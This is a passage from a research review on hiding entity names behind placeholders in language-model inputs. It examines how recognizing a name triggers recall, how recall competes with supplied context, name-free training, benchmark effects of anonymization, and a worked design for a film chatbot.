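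When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown. The heads that extract facts attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to famous names.

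This is good evidence that recognizing a name helps start recall, at least in small models. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it had no record of him. The features behind this refusal seem to be active by default in any chat. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers turned on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

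A model can recognize a name without remembering the right fact about it. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active for his name, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognized Karpathy, which was enough to turn off the refusal, and then guessed a plausible paper. The reply that Julia Roberts was Tom Hanks's wife could have arisen the same way.

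In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), four Polish language models answered questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Their internal activity separated famous entities from fabricated ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But among known entities, measures of how that activity was spread separated right answers from false ones no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first token. A familiar name can therefore lead a model either to recall a true fact that nobody supplied or to invent a fact. Hiding the name might prevent both kinds of detachment.

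In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by far more than their normal range to get interesting effects, and turning on the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### How the context suppresses recall

The best evidence that recall competes with the context comes from models that can also read images. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven such models a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by a question. The question either named the entity or showed a picture of it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model could identify the entity and had answered correctly without the false statement. These are some of the shares of remembered answers:

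| Model | Fact | Entity named | Entity pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Building's country | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Artist | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Building's country | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist | 13.1% | 6.7% |

Most models, but not Gemma-3-27B, relied more on memory when they were given a picture. To find out why, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the false statement in the early layers of three models, which shifted the models strongly toward the remembered answer. When the researchers blocked the same attention but kept the MLPs at the name working as they would without the block, most of the shift disappeared.

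The statement therefore seems to work largely by weakening the model's recall at the name, before the remembered fact can affect the answer. The model takes longer to identify what a picture shows, so the suppression comes too late to prevent recall.

This supports the idea of competition but also limits how much hiding names can achieve. If a written fact already suppresses most of the recall that a written name would trigger, a placeholder can remove little more. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave a named building's remembered country only 2% of the time. A placeholder could remove much more recall in Ministral-3-8B, which gave the remembered country 89% of the time.

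The order of the prompt may also matter, because these models process text from left to right and each word can draw only on what comes before it. Paraselli and colleagues put the false statement before the name. Sheikhi's group put the triplets after the conversation, so the triplets couldn't suppress recall when the models processed "Zodiac" in an earlier turn. Moving the triplets above the conversation would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the explanation is right, hiding names should then help less.

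Even irrelevant text can interfere with recall. Jeripity Venkata cites a study in which six models abandoned their trained answer in over 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

### Memory heads and context heads

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads can switch between promoting remembered answers and promoting answers from the context. Earlier researchers had proposed that different heads play these two roles. If the groups were fixed, an experimenter could measure the competition between memory and context directly, or settle it by disabling one group. Li, Chen and Tong disabled individual heads in Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capitals. Disabling one head raised the probability of the supplied false capital by 0.13 when the falsehood was a single sentence,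 but lowered it by 0.17 when the falsehood was a fluent passage, so the head had worked against the supplied answer in the first case and for it in the second. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

Combining interventions didn't work reliably either. With a fluent false passage, the probability of the answer the researchers wanted was 0.03. Their best single intervention raised it to 0.12 and the best three together to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

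The findings in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* make it hard to predict what hiding a name will do, because the same attention head can respond differently to a bare triplet and to a paragraph that states the same fact. The effect of hiding names on OpenDialKG may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that receives Wikipedia passages.

A simple control inside the network may still determine whether a model relies on the context or its prior knowledge. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that in each model it studied, a single direction in the activity of one layer encoded which of the two the model was following. The researchers found this direction in a fine-tuned model, but adjusting it also changed which source the chat and base models of the same family followed. If instructions act on the same control, they could increase reliance on the context without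 hiding any names, which might be why Sheikhi's stricter prompt had part of the effect of anonymization.

### What a placeholder leaves behind

Replacing a film's name with a placeholder leaves the description around it intact, so a model might still identify the film from its plot. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how often this kind of clue leads a model to recall a remembered answer. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of every article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers, using rules to keep the dates in order and the totals consistent. The other wording stayed the same, so a model could still have recognized the article on Apollo from its general content.

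This seldom led the nine models to give the old answer. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong replies matched the real-world answer, and some of these may be coincidences. OpenDialKG is a harder test in one respect, because the speakers' descriptions of a film are unchanged, whereas the fictional articles also had new dates and numbers.

Names that the anonymizer misses may cause more trouble than descriptions do. Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose toward half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. One likely reason is that a half-replaced article contains false statements about real people, which conflict with the model's memory. Replacing only some names with codes wouldn't create false statements, so accuracy should fall less, but it would still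 leave some familiar names to trigger recall.

None of these studies tested codes like those in the anonymized conversations. An invented name such as Wilson Brown activates features for unknown names, but a model may not treat P1 as a name at all. Some codes also have other meanings. "F1" usually refers to Formula One and is also the title of a 2025 film, so a recent model might recall something about the film when an anonymized conversation uses F1 for Iron Man. A longer code with no other meaning would avoid this. Researchers could also run Ferrando's features on the anonymized conversations to see whether P1 looks like a known entity, an unknown one or neither.

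### More reliance on the context, fewer right answers

Hiding names could still be harmful even if it does make a model rely more on the context. A model that reads about invented entities has to depend on the document, because it has no memory of them. Yet all nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested answered fewer questions correctly about the fictional articles. These are five of them:

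| Model | Real articles | Fictional articles | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 11% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 28% |

On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, every model's accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Questions that only required finding a stated fact were the most similar to using a triplet. When the answers to these questions changed, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for six of the nine models.

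Unfamiliar text may not be the main problem. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. The models may instead have lost the help memory gave them with particular answers, although the two sets of questions could also differ in difficulty. Longer reasoning didn't close the gap, and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before answering, lost more on the fictional articles than the version that doesn't.

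This result need not conflict with the higher scores on anonymized OpenDialKG, because the two tasks are scored differently. A question about a Wikipedia article has one right answer, and the model's memory of a real article usually agrees with the document, so recall mostly helps. In a reply about Zodiac, LLM-KAT gives credit only for the actor in the triplet, so other names the model correctly remembers count as wrong. Hiding names should therefore help most when many remembered facts would suit the reply and the developer wants one in particular, but it removes a useful check when memory and the supplied text support the same answer.

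Placeholders also remove more information than invented names do. "Udo König" suggests a German-speaking man, and a model could use that to choose a pronoun or guess a nationality. "P1" shows only that the entity is a person. This loss may be why GPT-3.5 did so badly when Wang and colleagues left their placeholders unexplained.

Finally, a model with nothing to recall won't necessarily use the supplied fact. It may decline to answer, as Haiku did about Michael Batkin, or make something up.

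Some questions in *MemoReason* can't be answered from the article, and the model should say so. If recall were the main reason models answer them anyway, replacing real names with invented ones should have helped. On the reasoning questions of this kind, two of the nine models improved significantly, by 2.3 and 4.2 points. OLMo-3-7B-Think got 5.5 points worse, so it more often gave an answer that the article didn't support. The other six showed no significant change.

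## Removing names from training text and benchmarks

Researchers were hiding names to force systems to read before large language models existed. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) turned about 313,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail into roughly a million questions. Each question was a bullet point from an article's summary with one name missing, such as "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson." Software then replaced the names in the article and the question with numbered markers. Clarkson became ent212, and the right answer, Oisin Tymon, became ent193.

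The group wanted to stop systems from answering without reading the article. A program trained on enough Daily Mail headlines can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without it. They also reshuffled the markers each time a system loaded an example, so it could not learn anything lasting about a marker such as ent212. Sheikhi and colleagues do not describe reshuffling for OpenDialKG. In their Iron Man conversation, the codes are numbered in order of appearance, so the person the chatbot should mention next has the highest number, and a model could choose P2 just because its number is highest.

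The best system answered 63.8% of the CNN questions correctly, compared with 33.2% for always choosing the most frequent marker. Replacing names with markers caused some of the errors. In one article, "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" had different markers, and the system lost credit for choosing the wrong one. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) reports that later research found the markers less effective than expected.

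### Training on text without names

Replacing names with codes in a question can't remove the facts a large language model learned in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes models trained from the start on text with codes in place of names. Software looked for 11 types of name, including people, places, organizations and works of art, and replaced each name it found with a code such as PERSON184. A name kept the same code throughout a document, but "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" would generally get different codes. The researchers kept dates and numbers so that the text stayed coherent. After checking 50 documents by hand, they estimated that the software had missed 10% to 13% of the names, and they suspect that most of these were obscure.

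The researchers trained models in pairs, one on the original text and one on the coded text, with the same design and amount of data. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. Both models in a pair then trained on examples from each test. For the nameless model, software coded the question and any evidence, then restored the real names in the answer. These are the scores, in percent, for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of training text:

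| Test | Evidence supplied? | Ordinary model | Nameless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | No | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD | No | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA | Yes | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Yes | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| HaluBench (spotting false answers) | Yes | 64.3 | 74.7 |

Without evidence, no model trained on text with names removed scored above 3.9%, which the paper calls near-random. If the software also replaced names in the test questions with codes, low scores were inevitable, because no one could answer a question about where PERSON74 was born without evidence. The paper lists the same average, 2.9%, for a version that kept the real names at test time. That score would rule out the codes as the only explanation, but the paper discusses only that version's other scores, so the researchers may not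 have measured this one separately.

When given evidence, the nameless model did better on every test. It also did better when a search engine supplied five Wikipedia passages that might not contain the answer. For pairs of models trained on 10 billion tokens, the score rose from 35.7 to 44.9 on Natural Questions, from 52.8 to 63.4 on TriviaQA and from 79.6 to 84.2 on FEVER. The nameless models also declined to answer 7 or 8 percentage points more often.

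Part of the gain may come from answers being easier to produce. The nameless model's vocabulary includes whole codes, so it can copy PERSON442 in one step, whereas the ordinary model needs several steps to write "Leonardo DiCaprio". That can't explain the gain on FEVER, where the answer is a verdict on a claim. It is also unclear why replacing names with codes should add 5.7 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge in which names hardly matter.

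### Does the model have to forget?

The obvious explanation is that the nameless model uses the evidence because it has nothing else to use. The researchers also trained versions with only some of the names coded, and one that started as an ordinary model and then continued training on coded text. Their results don't fit that explanation very well:

| Training text | Average without evidence | Average on factual questions with evidence |
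|---|---|---|
| All names visible | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Half of the detected names coded | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| Three quarters coded | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| All coded | 2.9 | 48.1 |
| Names visible first, then coded | 28.5 | 46.8 |

The model in the last row lost less than a fifth of the recall that full coding removes, yet it got about three quarters of full coding's improvement with evidence. The model with half the names coded lost more recall and improved less. Practice at following codes through a document may therefore matter more than forgetting. Some of the improvement could also come from the extra training, since the paper does not report results for an ordinary model trained for longer on text with names.

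This suggests that a model with its memory largely intact can still get better at using evidence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to hide names only at the time of use. But the researchers didn't test that approach directly, which would require giving the ordinary model coded questions and evidence, as Sheikhi and colleagues did with their chatbots. They ran only the reverse test, giving a nameless model real names. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than two points.

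The two methods also fail differently. If software misses a name in a conversation, an ordinary chatbot can recall everything it learned about that person, while a model trained on text without names has little to recall. But that model can't help when the evidence is missing, and it has to be trained from scratch. Nobody has shown that the method works at full scale. The largest training set here had 20 billion tokens, and Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 1,800 times as many.

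One of the paper's examples shows how hiding a name can make a score misleading. The question was whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, and the software replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195. The nameless model correctly answered "no" with 61% confidence. The paper presents this as better reasoning, but the answer depends on what PRODUCT195 is, so the model can only have guessed.

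### Eleven benchmarks with the names hidden

Deußer and colleagues tested ordinary models, replacing names with codes only at inference. They gave 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks to five models, ranging from the 7-billion-parameter Teuken to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered the questions both with the original names and with codes such as LOC-1 in their place. A program restored the names in the coded answers before scoring.

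One would expect codes to do little harm when the input contains everything the task requires, and more when the model has to add knowledge of its own. Eight of the benchmarks are fairly easy to sort this way. The changes below are averages over the five models, in points out of 100:

| Benchmark | Task | Is the needed information in the input? | Change with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSR | Reasoning about a story | Mostly | −0.8 |
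| EQ-Bench | Judging emotions in a dialogue | Mostly | −1.4 |
| WMT 2014 | Translating a sentence | Mostly | −2.8 |
| RGB | Answering from retrieved documents | Mostly | −34.6 |
| ARC | School science | No | −1.2 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | No | −4.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional questions | No | −6.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | No | +3.8 |

Scores on the other three benchmarks fell by between 1.8 and 3.8 points. ARC's small drop means little because its questions contain fewer than one name on average and Teuken scored zero on them with or without the names.

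RGB is the main exception. Its questions come with documents, much as a chatbot's input comes with triplets, yet every model lost between 22 and 48 points. Deußer and colleagues think the task depends on information that the codes hide. But a model can still tell who directed F2 from a document that reads "P1 directed F2". A more likely cause is that some names had one code in the question and another in the documents. An RGB input mentions about 35 different entities, compared with 9 in a MUSR story, so there are many more chances for this to happen. The paper prints no examples from RGB, so this is hard to check. Such mismatches are much less likely in OpenDialKG, which has only one or two short triplets per turn.

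In another of the group's tests, GPT-4o mini scored lower on MUSR when anonymization made entities harder to tell apart. It scored 70 when each entity had its own code, 58 when entities of the same type shared a marker such as "[CITY]", and 52 when one marker replaced every name. Telling the model that the input was anonymized made no consistent difference.

### Questions that codes break

The published examples are more informative than the averages. In one, a question gave the euro's price as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asked what had happened. The tool hid both amounts, and the model answered that the euro had fallen. Without the amounts, no reader could have known whether it had risen or fallen.

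In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced the names of the Earth and the Sun with placeholders but left the Moon. The right option became "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2", and the model chose a different one. A careful reader could still find the right answer here, since only that option has the Moon blocking something, although Deußer and colleagues say that removing key names can make the right answer impossible to identify.

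Replacing names with codes can also raise a score by accident. A medical question offered four types of protein, and the tool replaced three of them with PROD-1, PROD-2 and PROD-3. The model had chosen D when all the names were visible, but now chose A, the only option still named, and scored full marks. That score was apparently a mistake, because the reference answer printed beside the example is C. In another case, the model gave the same correct answer both times, but only the anonymized reply was in the format that the scoring program accepted.

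With names hidden, four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA by 1 to 8 points, while GPT-4o mini lost a point. The benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions, and Deußer and colleagues suggest that hiding a name keeps it from triggering the false association.

### Recognizing a company without its name

Replacing names with codes prevents recall only if the model doesn't identify the people from the rest of the text. One of the CNN articles from 2015 describes ent164 as a martial-arts star born on March 10, 1940, who has counted to infinity twice. The systems of the time had no stored knowledge of Chuck Norris, but a current model would recognize him from this description.

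Finance researchers have measured this kind of recognition because a model that recognizes the company in an old news story may have memorized what happened to the share price, which can spoil their experiments. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested models that choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. They removed company names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from summaries of company news, but kept business figures such as earnings. For each of 400 summaries, a model had to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same industry.

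The three wrong companies had also been in the news about as often as the right one. Guessing from the amount of news coverage alone would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, and Laya, an open-weight model, was right 32% of the time.

Choosing from four is easier than naming a company outright. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o anonymized text with no list of candidates:

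| Anonymized text | Companies | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of an earnings call | Large | 65.8% |
| Transcript of an earnings call | Medium | 40.8% |
| Transcript of an earnings call | Small | 30.9% |
| A month of headlines | Largest tenth | 55.6% |
| One headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% |

The model identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from every one of their calls. It also identified Ethan Allen, a furniture company, from a passage about wholesale backlogs, retail design centers and a large contract order. A single headline contains much less information, but the model's 7.5% accuracy on headlines was still about five times the rate of random guessing.

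A model seems able to recognize a company from text it hasn't seen before. GPT-4o named the company for 28.6% of the monthly groups of headlines published after its training data ended, compared with 21.1% of earlier groups. There were only 133 later groups, but GPT-4o was evidently matching descriptions to companies it knew.

More thorough anonymization can work on shorter texts. In Mullins's procedure, one model repeatedly hides names and rewrites an article until a second model can no longer identify the company. Models then did no better than chance on more than 500,000 financial news articles. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same approach on their transcripts, so length probably explains much of the difference. The kind of text also matters. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that models could often identify people in anonymized Wikipedia text but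 struggled with court decisions. Conversations about popular films are surely more like the Wikipedia text.

A model that recognizes an entity may still not use what it remembers about it. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring company names barely improved one commercial model's forecasts, raising their correlation with price moves from 0.026 to 0.029. But the model had already recognized 74% of the companies without their names, so restoring the names gave it little new information.

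Nobody appears to have run a recognition test on the OpenDialKG codes. It would be easy to copy Dehkordi's design by showing a model an anonymized conversation and asking which of four similar films F1 is. Repeating the question after each message would show how many messages the model needs to identify the film. If models usually recognized it by the third or fourth message, hiding the names could not be preventing much recall after that point.

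### Hiding and restoring names in one turn

Suppose a developer builds a film chatbot that hides names before each call to the model and restores them afterwards. A user has just watched Zodiac and asks who else is in it:

| | With names | With codes |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "I just watched Zodiac. Who's in it besides RDJ?" | "I just watched F1. Who's in it besides P1?" |
| First triplet | (Zodiac, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) | (F1, starred_actors, P1) |
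| Second triplet | (Zodiac, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal) | (F1, starred_actors, P2) |
| Reply | "Jake Gyllenhaal is in it too." | "P2 is in it too." |

The program replaces the names in the message and triplets with codes and saves a list of which name each code stands for. The model receives only the right-hand column. When it replies with "P2", the program looks up the code and sends the name "Jake Gyllenhaal" to the user.

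The weakest point is the nickname "RDJ". If the program doesn't connect it with Robert Downey Jr., it will give the nickname a separate code, P3. The model then receives a question about who is in F1 besides P3, along with triplets that list P1 and P2. "P1 is in it" is a sensible reply to that question, but after the names are restored, the user sees that Robert Downey Jr. is in Zodiac. LLM-KAT would give this reply full marks because it is true and attached to a supplied triplet, even though it names the actor the user excluded.

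The program could also miss a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested 12 language models, which found 20% to 40% fewer of the real human names that could be mistaken for something else than of more recognizable names. Film titles such as *Up* and *Her* must be at least as difficult to recognize. If "Zodiac" stays in the message while the triplets refer to F1, the model may well name Mark Ruffalo from memory, and the user would see nothing wrong.

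Restoring the names can also go wrong. The model may write a code that isn't on the list, like the country-name marker in the earlier question about Europe, and the user would then see the raw code. A program that replaces "P1" wherever it occurs would turn P12 into "Robert Downey Jr.2". The program also has to keep the same list for the whole conversation, because if it starts a new one at every turn, P2 could be Gyllenhaal in one message and someone else in the next.

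If the coded reply contains a real name that wasn't in the coded input, the model must have remembered or invented it. The developer can detect this automatically and ask for another reply. Detection is much harder when all the names are visible.

### The background that goes missing

Suppose the user asks whether Zodiac would be too frightening for a twelve-year-old. If the title is visible, almost any model can use its training to identify the film as one about a serial killer. With codes in place of names, the model has only the information that P1 and P2 star in F1, so it has to decline or guess. Telling it to use only the triplets wouldn't help, because they don't contain the answer.

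Missing background can also change how a model interprets the remaining facts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. Removing the company's name and the number of layoffs makes the two announcements identical.

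In one test of anonymization, GPT-4o mini read earnings calls and estimated each company's risk of a credit downgrade within a year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates were more accurate with the original transcripts, and the estimates from anonymized ones added no detectable information. About 59% of the loss in accuracy came from passages that the model cited in both versions but judged differently. In a separate test, keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names did.

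The film chatbot's developer could restore some background by adding triplets for the genre, the year and the age rating. This keeps the model relying on facts the developer has chosen, but every added fact makes the film easier to recognize. For example, a 2007 crime film about a series of unsolved murders in San Francisco is recognizable as Zodiac even if a code replaces its title. For questions the triplets can't answer, it may be better to send the model the real title and let it use its memory.
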